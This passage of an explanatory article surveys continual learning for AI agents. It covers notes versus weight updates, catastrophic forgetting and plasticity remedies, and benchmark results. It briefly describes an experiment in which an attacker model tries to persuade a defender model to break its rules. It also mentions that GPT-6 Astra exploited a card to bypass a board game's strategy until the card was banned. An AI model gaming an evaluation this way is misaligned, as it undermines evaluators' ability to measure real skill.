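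When Zhang and colleagues increased the amount of irrelevant material in the context from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, success on the puzzles fell by less than four percentage points. But adding more solved puzzles didn't help. GPT-5.4 scored 43.4% with 400 solved puzzles in its context and 41.2% with 1,200, a difference that could easily be chance.

Agents have to merge lessons at least some of the time. When GPT-5.4 wrote each batch of lessons without seeing the earlier ones, it couldn't check what it had already recorded. In one version of the experiment, it accumulated nearly five times as many entries as when it could see the earlier lessons, and the entries eventually exceeded its context window.

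### What text can and can't carry

There is good evidence that text can carry facts and procedures. The bank agent's rules named particular products, tools and actions, and they helped even a model that hadn't written them. The evidence is weaker for facts that depend on one another. If a customer moves to another city, an agent should also question its note about which branch she uses. *MEME* tested six memory systems on changes like this. On average, they worked out how a change affected a dependent fact in 2.9% of cases, although they were adequate at retrieving facts that hadn't changed. Stronger models didn't close the gap, except in a file-based agent running Claude Opus 4.7.

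Text can also record preferences. An assistant with a note that someone is vegetarian can suggest better recipes. The difficulty is again knowing when the note applies. *PersistBench* studies assistants that bring up personal details where they don't belong, or reinforce a user's beliefs when a neutral answer would be better.

The argument that text can't carry tacit skill, ability that people have but can't fully explain, rests on intuition. In Dwarkesh Patel's examples, a saxophone student can't learn to play from written notes, and a biologist might struggle to write down how a macrophage differs from a similar-looking dot. But a memory store could also hold examples, such as two hundred labelled images of dots, and a model might learn the difference from those in context. Researchers could test whether that is enough by giving the same images to one copy of a model as stored cases and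 to another as training data, then comparing the two on new slides.

Another intuition is that text can't convey new concepts, because a note has to explain a new idea using ideas the model already has. Students can learn the definition of a derivative in a minute, but they usually need weeks of exercises before they can use it without effort or notice where it applies. A model that has to reread the definition in every episode may always be like a student who has just learned it. On the other hand, the model already knows much mathematics, science and law from training, so most of the ideas it meets at work may be new combinations of ones it has.

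## Carrying lessons between episodes in the weights

With enough training, a language model can apply a lesson without looking it up, as a student can after enough exercises. But the model stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on recent work can erase some of what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

### How new training overwrites old knowledge

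A model with two weights can show how training on a new example makes a model get an old one wrong. The model multiplies each part of its input by a weight and adds the results. With the weights (1, 1), it outputs 2 for the input (1, 1), which is correct. Suppose a developer then trains it to output 0 for the input (1, 0), for which it currently outputs 1. Because the second part of this input is zero, the second weight doesn't affect the output, and gradient descent changes only the first weight. The weights become (0, 1), and the output for (1, 0) is now correct. But the output for (1, 1) is now 1, although the correct output is still 2.

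The model didn't run out of room, since the weights (0, 2) would give both correct answers. Training missed them because the developer used only the new example, which contains no information about the old one. In a linear model like this, one step of gradient descent changes the old answer by

$$-\eta\, e\,(x_{\text{new}} \cdot x_{\text{old}})$$

where *e* is the error on the new example and η the size of the step. Here all three factors equal 1, so the old answer falls by 1. If the new input had been (1, −1), the last factor would have been zero and the old answer would have stayed the same. The less two inputs overlap in this sense, the less the model forgets.

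A network's score on an old task can drop sharply even when much of the underlying knowledge remains. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen points to studies in which most of the damage was near the network's output, while earlier layers still held much of what the old task required. Researchers could then restore the old skill fairly easily by retraining the last layers. A deployed agent, however, would still fail at the old task until somebody noticed and retrained it.

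### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained small image-recognition networks on thousands of successive tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, and was then tested on new images of both. Early on, the networks got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, and some did worse. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because the networks were tested on each task right after training on it. The tasks also didn't get harder.

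The researchers also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, its walking improved for about 3 million training steps and then got much worse, although its environment had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed every time.

Inside these networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become near copies of one another. A unit that never responds contributes nothing and usually receives no correction from gradient descent either, so ordinary training can't revive it. The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, replaces such units as training goes on. It keeps a running measure of how much each unit contributes,

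$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

where *h* is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections. Every so often, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest *u*, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. At first the new unit therefore has no effect on the network's answers, and the algorithm protects it for a while so that it has time to become useful. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates.

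With this small change, the image networks kept their ability to learn over thousands of tasks. A penalty on large weights, a much older technique, also prevented most of the decline. The paper, co-written by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, concludes that gradient descent alone is not enough to keep a network learning indefinitely.

It is much less clear whether large language models have this problem. Dohare and colleagues didn't test any, because a systematic study would have required many training runs costing millions of dollars each. They also say the problem may not occur when there are only a few tasks. It might therefore affect an agent that updated its weights every day for years, but not a model that goes through a handful of training stages.

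### Does scale solve the problem?

Lampinen thinks earlier research made both problems look worse than they are, because it used small networks without pretraining. He argues that language models could not exist if each stage of training erased what the model learned in the previous one, since the stages use very different material. He also cites experiments in which wider networks forgot less than narrower ones, and pretrained networks forgot less than those trained from scratch. The benefit of pretraining grew with size.

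The overlap formula suggests one reason size would help. Two random directions in a space with *d* dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the maximum, which is 10% for a hundred dimensions and 0.1% for a million. A larger network therefore has more room to store new material without disturbing the old. Real tasks aren't random directions, though. Two programming languages will overlap in a network of any size, and some of that overlap is useful because knowledge of one can help with the other.

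The evidence on plasticity supports the same conclusion. When Dohare and colleagues varied the size of a network that learned to read scrambled digits, the smallest network lost the most plasticity, although even the largest lost some. Lampinen adds that normalisation, a standard component of language models, can reduce this loss, but Dohare and colleagues found that it made it worse in their networks.

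Scale probably makes forgetting easier to manage but does not eliminate it, and some evidence suggests that scale can make it worse. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which larger language models forgot more than smaller ones during fine-tuning, possibly because they had more to lose. Models with several billion weights can still forget a great deal. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on an instruction-following test from 74.3% to 35.3%.

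### Rehearsing old material and limiting change

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Suppose the developer of the two-weight model alternates between the two examples and fully corrects the model each time. From (0, 1), training on the old example moves the weights to (0.5, 1.5), and training on the new one then moves them to (0, 1.5). The error on the old input halves with every round, and the weights approach (0, 2), where the model answers both examples correctly.

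Replay works well, but it requires more training as experience accumulates. If an agent trained every evening on everything it had done, it would process 31,375 days' worth of material over a working year of 250 days, compared with 250 if it trained on each day's experience only once. It could replay a sample instead, but the sample would have to cover everything worth keeping. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that modern models have gone through many rounds of training, so a developer would have to preserve both general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions.

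Full replay doesn't prevent loss of plasticity either. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to recognise 100 kinds of image, adding five new kinds at a time and keeping all the old images in the training data. Its final accuracy was 5% lower than that of a fresh network trained on all 100 kinds at once. Continual backpropagation removed the difference.

A second remedy limits how far the model can drift from its original state. The training then minimises

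$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new material, $\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value of weight *i*, $F_i$ measures how important that weight was for earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the limit. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method that DeepMind introduced in 2017, works in this way. With equal importance for both weights and λ = 1, the two-weight model ends up at (0.5, 1) and is wrong by 0.5 on both inputs. Unlike replay, the limit produces a compromise here even though a perfect solution exists. In reinforcement learning, developers often limit changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights.

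Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method related to both remedies. After the chemistry training, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six general benchmarks had fallen from 65.5% to 53.4%. They then trained it on general prompts to behave more like the original model. This raised the average to 60.2% and barely changed the chemistry score. The model regained a little over half of what it had lost from training on only one new task.

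### Changing only a few memory slots

Another way to avoid interference is to store new knowledge in weights that old knowledge doesn't depend on. For example, we could add a third weight to the two-weight model that starts at 0 and affects only the answer to the new input. If training changes only this weight, setting it to −1, the new answer becomes 0 and the old one stays at 2.

Lin and colleagues did this in a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, of which the model consults only a few for each token. Training every slot that the model consulted still caused forgetting, because some of those slots also served general purposes such as grammar. They therefore looked for slots that the new material used much more than ordinary text did. The score for slot *i* is

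$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where *c*(*i*) counts how often the new material uses the slot, |*B*| is the number of batches of ordinary text and *b*(*i*) the number of those that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that appears in all of them scores zero, however often the new material uses it. For a slot that appears in only nine, the second factor is about 4.6. Search engines use the same formula to find the words that distinguish one document from others.

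The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, and each update changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots. Lin and colleagues compared this with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of general knowledge. The model's score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model also learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods.

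This is a large difference, but part of it may come from the choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. Lin and colleagues used a simpler optimiser for their method because it reduced forgetting further. They report that it did not similarly help the other two methods, and that their method forgot less even with the same optimiser. The model was also small, and it was learning facts, which an agent could have kept in a file. Their approach needed a model pretrained with a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes that requirement by adding memory layers to existing models, and again reports rapid learning with little forgetting.

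### Letting the model teach itself

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate someone else's answers word for word. The model picks up the answers' length, phrasing and format along with the skill, and these changes can interfere with unrelated abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation fine-tuning avoids much of this by using the model's ability to learn in context.

The method uses the same model in two roles. The teacher sees a question together with an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes its own answer, and at each token the training moves its probabilities towards those of the teacher, who has read the expert's answer and is reacting to the student's text. In its basic form, the training minimises

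$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

which measures how much the student's distribution over answers to question *x* differs from the teacher's, given the expert answer *c*. Where the two already agree, little changes. The weights gradually take on the behaviour that the expert answer produced when it was in the context.

Each row in the table below is a separate experiment with a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The original model averaged 65.5% on the general benchmarks.

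| Skill | Score before training (%) | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation | General benchmarks after fine-tuning | General benchmarks after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Using software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught each skill better than ordinary fine-tuning did, and it lowered the average score on the general benchmarks by at most one point. But the score for following instructions fell by 7.5 points after the chemistry training, to 66.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 35.3%.

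When one model learned the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with self-distillation but lost much of them with ordinary fine-tuning. But three skills is a short sequence, and a small loss at each step could add up over hundreds of updates. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that self-distillation favours learning over retention because it treats the teacher's behaviour as the complete target at every step.

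The method also needs a capable model and good demonstrations. With a model of 3 billion weights, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, because the model was too weak to use the expert's answer well. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by four points at 7 billion weights and by seven points at 14 billion. Training took about four times as long. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

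They also compared self-distillation with looking things up. They taught the model about nine natural disasters from 2025, which happened after its pretraining. It answered 89% of the questions fully correctly after self-distillation, 80% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 91% when it instead had the right article in its context. In this small test, weights held facts nearly as well as text did, but a company whose search works still has little reason to store facts in weights.

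### Producing the weight change without training

Even fast fine-tuning takes too long to run after every conversation. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, therefore trained a second network that reads a document and directly produces a change to the first model's weights. The change takes the form of a LoRA adapter,

$$W' = W + \alpha B A$$

where *W* is one of the model's original weight matrices, α a scaling factor, and *A* and *B* two much thinner matrices. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. With eight rows in *A* and eight columns in *B*, the adapter needs only 64,000.

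The second network trained on a large collection of documents and questions. Training compared the answers of a model that had a document in its context with those of a model that had only the adapter for that document, and adjusted the second network to make the answers more alike. Once trained, the second network could produce an adapter for a new document in a single pass.

The researchers tested this on Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion weights. On short passages, the model with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it achieved with the passage in its context. On a benchmark with longer documents, it reached 85.7% after an update that took a fifth of a second. Ordinary training on 25 generated questions took almost eight minutes per document and reached 74.5%. More training would probably have raised that score above the adapter's, but it would have taken even longer.

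Each of these tests used one document at a time. The original weights stay frozen, so removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, and forgetting in the usual sense can't accumulate. Learning doesn't accumulate either, unless somebody combines the adapters. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that while an adapter is active, the model may assume that every question is about the adapter's document.

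Later work addresses model size and the combination of adapters separately. *Internalizer* (2026) produces adapters for a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter, the model correctly predicted the next token of an unseen document 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without it. However, the documents had at most 4,096 tokens, which easily fits in the context, and repeating a text is easier than using what it says. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines adapters for several documents into one. An agent with a year of experience would need to merge thousands, and its lessons could interfere with one another much as they do in ordinary weights.

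### Updating different parts at different speeds

Nested Learning, a framework from Google Research, lets parts of a network change at different speeds, much as people remember a phone number for a minute and their native language for life. Fast parts change with the immediate context, slower parts absorb longer-lasting patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. In a programming agent, a fast part might pick up today's error message, while a slower part gradually learns that many tests failing at once may mean a problem with the environment. A single strange day would have little effect on the slow parts.

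According to IBM, Google's prototype, Hope, beat a standard transformer at predicting text and answering common-sense questions, and beat some rival designs at finding a detail in a long text. These tests are weak evidence of whether a model can learn a series of new jobs without losing old ones, and IBM's account omits the model size, task sequence and any measure of forgetting. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, thinks the results suggest less interference with earlier learning but not a solution to forgetting. For now, Nested Learning is a promising design supported by much less evidence than sparse memory or self-distillation.

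### When weights beat context, and when they don't

None of these experiments closely matches the conditions of a working agent, which meets each situation once and can't go back to try something else. Fallah and colleagues built a system for these conditions. It records an agent's work, trains a LoRA adapter on the records in the background and loads the updated adapter while the agent keeps working. It keeps each record available for several updates so that the agent can learn more from a single experience.

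They tested it with Qwen3-8B on 100 scenarios. In each one, the model had to follow several rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, and the attacker adapted as the defender improved. The defender kept to its rules 27.2% of the time without any learning, and finished slightly lower, at 24.1%, with earlier scenarios in its context. Three methods of changing the weights finished at 43.9%, 49.0% and 75.2%. The best was a form of self-distillation in which the teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt.

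That final score includes scenarios the model had already learned from. On scenarios it hadn't reached yet, the best method averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for in-context learning. Its scores on earlier scenarios also fell less, by 4.2 points compared with 8.9. The measure covered only the 100 scenarios, so it doesn't show whether the model got worse at mathematics or programming.

With one of the weaker training methods, performance improved as old records stayed available for reuse longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. By then the model had changed so much that the old records no longer reflected how it behaved.

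Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using a slightly larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. Their agents worked through 109 tasks in four environments, such as a single company-style database or codebase. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task. The table gives the average success rate, using the best of four ways of choosing which past attempts to put in the context.

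| Change to the weights | Without past attempts in context (%) | With past attempts in context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 49.4 |
| Self-distillation | 27.1 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 51.6 |

In this study, in-context learning helped far more than training did, and the kind of self-distillation that worked best in the other study gave no improvement by itself. Combining in-context learning with reinforcement learning scored highest, but only by about two points, little more than the uncertainty in the scores.

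The studies' results probably differ in large part because the agents had different things to learn. Tasks in one database share facts, such as where to find a particular table, and an agent can read these in its old records. Resisting a persuasive attacker is closer to a habit, and an 8-billion-weight model may be unable to learn that habit by reading about earlier attacks. However, Fallah and colleagues tested only one kind of task, and a better selection of records might have helped.

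Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that the two kinds of learning changed different things. Agents with past attempts in their context spent less time looking up how the environment worked, but in the database tasks they increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to test it. Reinforcement learning restored much of this checking, and the agents still spent less time on the other lookups. This fits the idea that text is a good way to give an agent facts and that training is a better way to shape how it uses them.

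Their reinforcement learning compared 16 attempts at the same task to work out which behaviour was better. But an agent that negotiates with a real customer gets only one attempt, so it couldn't use that method.

### A shared model and an agent with its own job

A developer that regularly retrained a shared model on its users' records could give it far more experience than any one employee has. But *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that this retraining improves only the model's general understanding of how things work, not its knowledge of its particular situation. Models trained this way might become excellent programmers but still be unable to take over a whole job.

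Suppose 70% of companies need to start a database before they run their tests. A shared model that learns from all their records, and can't tell the companies apart, will tend to start the database 70% of the time. That is a sensible guess for a new customer, but not for one whose setup the agent has already seen a hundred times. With better training, the model would learn to check first, which is a useful general skill, but each new agent would still have to check.

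Training the weights on a single job is also more likely to cause forgetting. A shared model trains on data from a broad mixture of users, which limits forgetting in much the same way as replay. One agent's experience is scarce and narrow, and Lin and colleagues point out that further training is most likely to damage general abilities under these conditions. In their experiments, full fine-tuning and LoRA learned much better from varied rewritings of whole documents than from single facts.

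### Why developers keep weights frozen

The first practical obstacle is deciding what to train on. Fallah and colleagues had an automatic check of whether the model had obeyed its rules, and Shenfeld and colleagues had expert answers. In an office, a user may accept code without reading it or reject correct work. Even automatic checks can be wrong. In one of Mirtaheri and colleagues' database tasks, an agent had to count loans in two categories and could list the counts in any order, but the grader accepted only one order. None of 64 attempts passed, although those the paper describes had the right counts. Training on these grades would teach an agent to avoid correct answers.

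Separate weights for each customer are also expensive. A model with 10 billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so full copies for 100,000 customers would need 2 petabytes. Adapters with 0.5% as many weights would need only 10 terabytes, which is easy to store. But a provider saves a lot of money by processing many customers' requests together with the same weights, which becomes more complicated when each customer has an adapter. Training also needs hardware. Fallah and colleagues used one high-end chip to run their model and a second to train it. Lampinen thinks such practical costs often prevent developers from combining notes with weight updates, more than any weakness in the methods does. He expects the costs to fall as smaller models become more capable.

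Evaluation may be the hardest of these problems. A developer can spend weeks testing a model before its release because the weights won't change afterwards. If 10,000 customers each had an agent that updated every night, the developer would have 10,000 new models to test every morning. Some might have lost abilities that no one thought to check, as the chemistry model did when it became worse at following instructions. "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust," Goodhart told IBM. According to *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many methods for keeping models aligned with people's intentions also assume a single, unchanging base model.

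Stored notes can also make an agent behave differently from the version its developer tested, but people can read the notes. After a night of training, the only practical way to find out what has changed is to test the model again.

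## How much current agents improve with experience

To measure how much an agent improves with experience, researchers can run it twice on the same tasks, once with its experience kept from task to task and once with that experience wiped by the scaffold before each task. The agent's gain is its score with experience minus its score without. Testing the agent only after a month of work wouldn't measure this gain, because it might have scored just as well on its first day.

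Suppose agent A solves 70% of a company's tasks without experience and 72% with it, while agent B goes from 40% to 55%. Agent A is the better choice today, but nearly all of its ability came from training. It learned much less from experience than agent B did, gaining only 2 points compared with 15.

Agent A also had less room to improve, since it could gain at most 30 points and agent B could gain 60. Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain corrects for this:

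$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{r_{\text{kept}} - r_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{wiped}}}$$

where $r_{\text{kept}}$ and $r_{\text{wiped}}$ are the average scores in the two runs and $r_{\max}$ is the maximum score. Agent A achieved 7% of its possible improvement (2/30) and agent B 25% (15/60).

When two runs use the same tasks, the difficulty of the tasks affects both scores. Comparing an agent's scores on earlier and later tasks would require only one run, but the scores might rise because the later tasks are easier.

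### Six jobs with something to learn

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured gain in six simulated jobs. Each job is a sequence of tasks with a hidden structure that a model could not know from training but could discover as it worked.

In one job, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It can run up to 15 queries before each answer, and a correct answer earns more if it took fewer queries. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers such details can answer some questions with a single query, while one that hasn't learned them would need two or three. Halfway through, a migration changes some of the tables, so the agent also has to notice which parts of its knowledge are out of date.

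The table shows the normalised gain in each job for the system with the highest average gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. The percentages are calculated from the totals that Asawa and colleagues report.

| Job | Tasks | What the agent can discover | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and price effects in three stores | 71 |
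| Answering database questions | 40 | Where the data is and how the database encodes it | 25 |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels exist, including those now silent | 24 |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | How two codebases are organised | 23 |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits predict survival across several studies | 7 |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | 3 |

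The average is 25.4%, but almost half of it comes from the sales forecasts. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five domains of 100 linked tasks each, also reports that working through the tasks in sequence generally helps, though the benefit varies greatly between models and domains.

Some of the maximum scores are out of reach, so even a perfect learner would have gained less than four times as much as Sonnet. Full marks on the database questions require answering all 40 without any queries. Full marks on the radio job require listing every channel from the first scan onward, although some hardly transmit before the last third of the scans. A comparison with people would be more useful, and Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, mentions work on such a comparison for some of the jobs.

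### Plain context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a method for keeping experience. The simplest method left the whole history in the context window. In others, the model kept its own notes or used a dedicated memory system. Mem0 extracts memories at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after each task.

| Normalised gain (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
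|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 25.4 | 20.1 | 6.2 |
| Notes the model maintains | 18.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2 | – |
| ACE | – | 8.6 | – |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9 | 14.6 | – |

More capable models did not always learn more. With the whole history in context, Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than Sonnet 4.6, although their margins of error overlap.

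The results of Asawa and colleagues suggest that dedicated memory systems brought no clear advantage over plain in-context learning in sequences of this length. They draw the stronger conclusion that in-context learning outperforms these systems. With GPT-5.4, in-context learning gained clearly more than ACE, which also cost over three times as much to run, but practically the same as Mem0. The leaderboard averages differ somewhat from those in the paper and put Mem0 ahead, with 22.4% against 18.9%. The gain for GPT-5.4 with notes is also twice as high on the leaderboard as in the paper, at 15.6%.

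Some of the differences in gain may also come from noise in the wiped runs. GPT-5.4's wiped score on the software bugs ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19 across the five ways of keeping experience, even though it kept no experience in these runs. Asawa and colleagues ran each wiped baseline only once, and their margins of error for gain don't include this variation.

Keeping the whole history in context also avoids the problem that memory systems are meant to solve, because the agent never has to clear its context and goes through the entire job as one long episode. This is feasible for 40 database questions but not for a year of work.

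Stored memories did help over a longer simulated period. *SCLATE* (2026) simulated 30 workdays with ten models and two agent harnesses. For every model, every configuration with memory beat the same harness without memory. Adding a separate memory system to the harness's own memory helped less reliably, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Most of those cases involved Hermes, a harness whose own notes and skills were already strong.

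### How agents fail to learn

Asawa and colleagues noticed in particular that agents read too much into their latest result and failed to apply what they already knew.

In the furniture job, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year until 2039. One task later, it decided it had underestimated demand for the same product and forecast growth of about 16% a year, which raised its prediction for 2039 to 499. By then it had worked through nine forecasts, and a sensible analyst would not have doubled a long-term estimate because of one more year's result.

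The disease job shows the other failure, in which an agent has relevant evidence in its notes but doesn't use it. The agent has to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. Each study measures only some of the traits that define these groups, so the agent has to rely on earlier studies for the rest. By its fifteenth dataset, one agent had seen data on family history, cognitive tests and a relevant protein. But it dismissed 28 of the groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave all of them the same survival rates, which earned almost nothing.

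Agents also often clung to early mistakes in the database job, despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Telling an agent to rely on its memory more would help with the patient groups but make this problem worse, so the agent has to judge which old evidence still applies.

Bad judgement about this can make experience harmful. In 16 of the 72 combinations of system and job, the agent scored lower with its experience than without it, though several of these differences are small enough to be chance. The largest drop was in poker, where Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of poker winnings) when it started every hand afresh but only 115 when it kept notes. The opponent's style changes four times during the job, so one likely reason is that the notes led Sonnet to play against a style the opponent no longer used. For example, bluffing that worked against an opponent who folded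 too often would fail against one who never folds.

### Learning new things and keeping old ones

Plasticity, an agent's ability to adapt, can conflict with stability, its ability to retain useful knowledge. An agent that adapts quickly to a new opponent may forget what it knew about the old one, and an agent that retains everything may adapt slowly. Storing knowledge outside the weights doesn't remove this conflict. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, an agent that saves new records freely can learn faster, but it also fills its memory with duplicates and contradictions.

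Asawa and colleagues tried to separate stability from plasticity in each system's gain. They counted the gain on the first task after a change, such as the first question after a database migration, as stability, because the agent has only its old knowledge. They counted the gain on later tasks as plasticity, because by then the agent has had feedback from the new situation. Sonnet 4.6 with notes showed the most stability. Claude Code and the systems that kept their whole history in context showed the most plasticity. GPT-5.4 with its whole history showed almost no stability.

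Even an agent that retained everything would get a low stability figure, because each part of the gain is weighted by its number of tasks and only 2 of the 40 database questions are the first of their kind. Comparing two systems' stability therefore makes more sense than comparing one system's stability with its plasticity, but even that comparison rests on few tasks.

Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, consider this conflict part of what a benchmark should test. They say a continual learner has to accumulate reusable experience while avoiding interference from irrelevant experience, and argue that most existing benchmarks instead test retrieval and reasoning over long conversations or documents. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), their benchmark uses controlled streams of tasks in coding, deep research and language reasoning to test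 memory and the ability to combine lessons from different tasks. An agent can fail to improve because it didn't learn the relevant lesson or because an irrelevant one interfered. Experimenters can begin to tell these apart if they control which earlier tasks are relevant.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) isolates the second reason in a 12-round sequence of code repairs, in which the same families of problems recur. The researchers kept the stored skills the same and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. This alone determined whether a skill that helped with its own family improved or harmed performance overall. Limiting each skill to its own family prevents the damage, but also stops the skill from helping with other kinds of problems. An agent in an office would also have to work out for itself which family a new task belongs to.

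### Do newer models gain more?

In late November 2026, the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems. The newest model among them, Claude Opus 4.7, dates from April. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has better evidence about later models. It had models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a board game obscure enough that they probably hadn't memorised it in training.

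Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports results from July. Models played the game up to 30 times and took notes, but their scores stayed flat, far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives. Newer models scored higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they were better from the start. Like agent A, they showed no sign of learning more.

The models also explored little. Players choose their deck of cards before each game, and this choice can double the score they can reach, yet the models mostly stuck to a few types of deck. They had other problems besides poor exploration, because a guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later, more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

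Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* then introduced a measure of gain that compares two separate runs of the same model. In one run, the model plays ten games, and its score is the better of the last two. In the other, it plays only two games, knowing from the start that both count, and its score is the better of the two. Both scores come from two games, so the run with more practice doesn't also get more chances at a lucky result. The agent can still take notes during the two-game run, so the comparison measures the benefit of extra practice rather than of all experience.

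In July the difference was either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had achieved 5 more objectives after ten games than after two in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. The claim that models do not improve with practice at this game is therefore out of date. Epoch also observed that more capable models took better notes.

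It is less clear how far the improvement would continue. When Epoch tried runs of 18 games instead of ten, the extra practice had little effect, and Epoch dropped the longer runs in September. Epoch also had to ban one card because GPT-6 Astra had found a way to use it to bypass much of the game's strategy. Finding that trick is a kind of learning, and the best human player used it too, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can improve at the many small decisions that make up the rest of the game.

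### The Continual Learning Exam

Zhao and colleagues' *Continual Learning Exam* uses assignments closer to professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 "ladders" of five assignments, or levels, in the same job. In one ladder, a team makes chips from an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old version, reviews that version's security, and writes up the known defects for customers. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it doesn't reach count as failed.

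The weights stay frozen, but agents can carry notes and skills from one ladder to the next. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best among 17 combinations of harness and model, completing 42.2% of levels and 20.0% of full ladders with one submission per level. In a separate run, agents that failed a level received feedback about the general area of the problem and could revise their work once. Opus 5 completed 47.7% of levels and 23.3% of ladders in that run. Across all 17 combinations, the median improvement in levels completed was 5.3 percentage points.

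This improvement is not a gain in the sense used so far, because the agents kept their experience in both runs. The second run added feedback and a second try. An agent can use these to fix its current work without learning anything that helps it later, and a second try would raise scores somewhat even without feedback. With Claude Sonnet 5, the number of completed ladders rose from 8 to 23. Qwen3.8-Max passed more of the early levels in the second run but completed no additional ladders.

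The low completion rates partly reflect strict grading. A submission must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. An agent that satisfied each item 99% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a 27-item checklist only 76% of the time. An AI grader judges each item. It agreed with people on 96.9% of individual items, but one wrong decision is enough to fail a correct submission.

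### What an agent with no memory would score

The exam's main results don't show how much the agents learned. Imagine an agent with no memory that has a 75% chance of passing any level it reaches. It clears the first *k* levels of a ladder with probability $0.75^k$, so the share of all levels it completes is on average

$$\frac{0.75 + 0.75^2 + 0.75^3 + 0.75^4 + 0.75^5}{5} \approx 45.8\%$$

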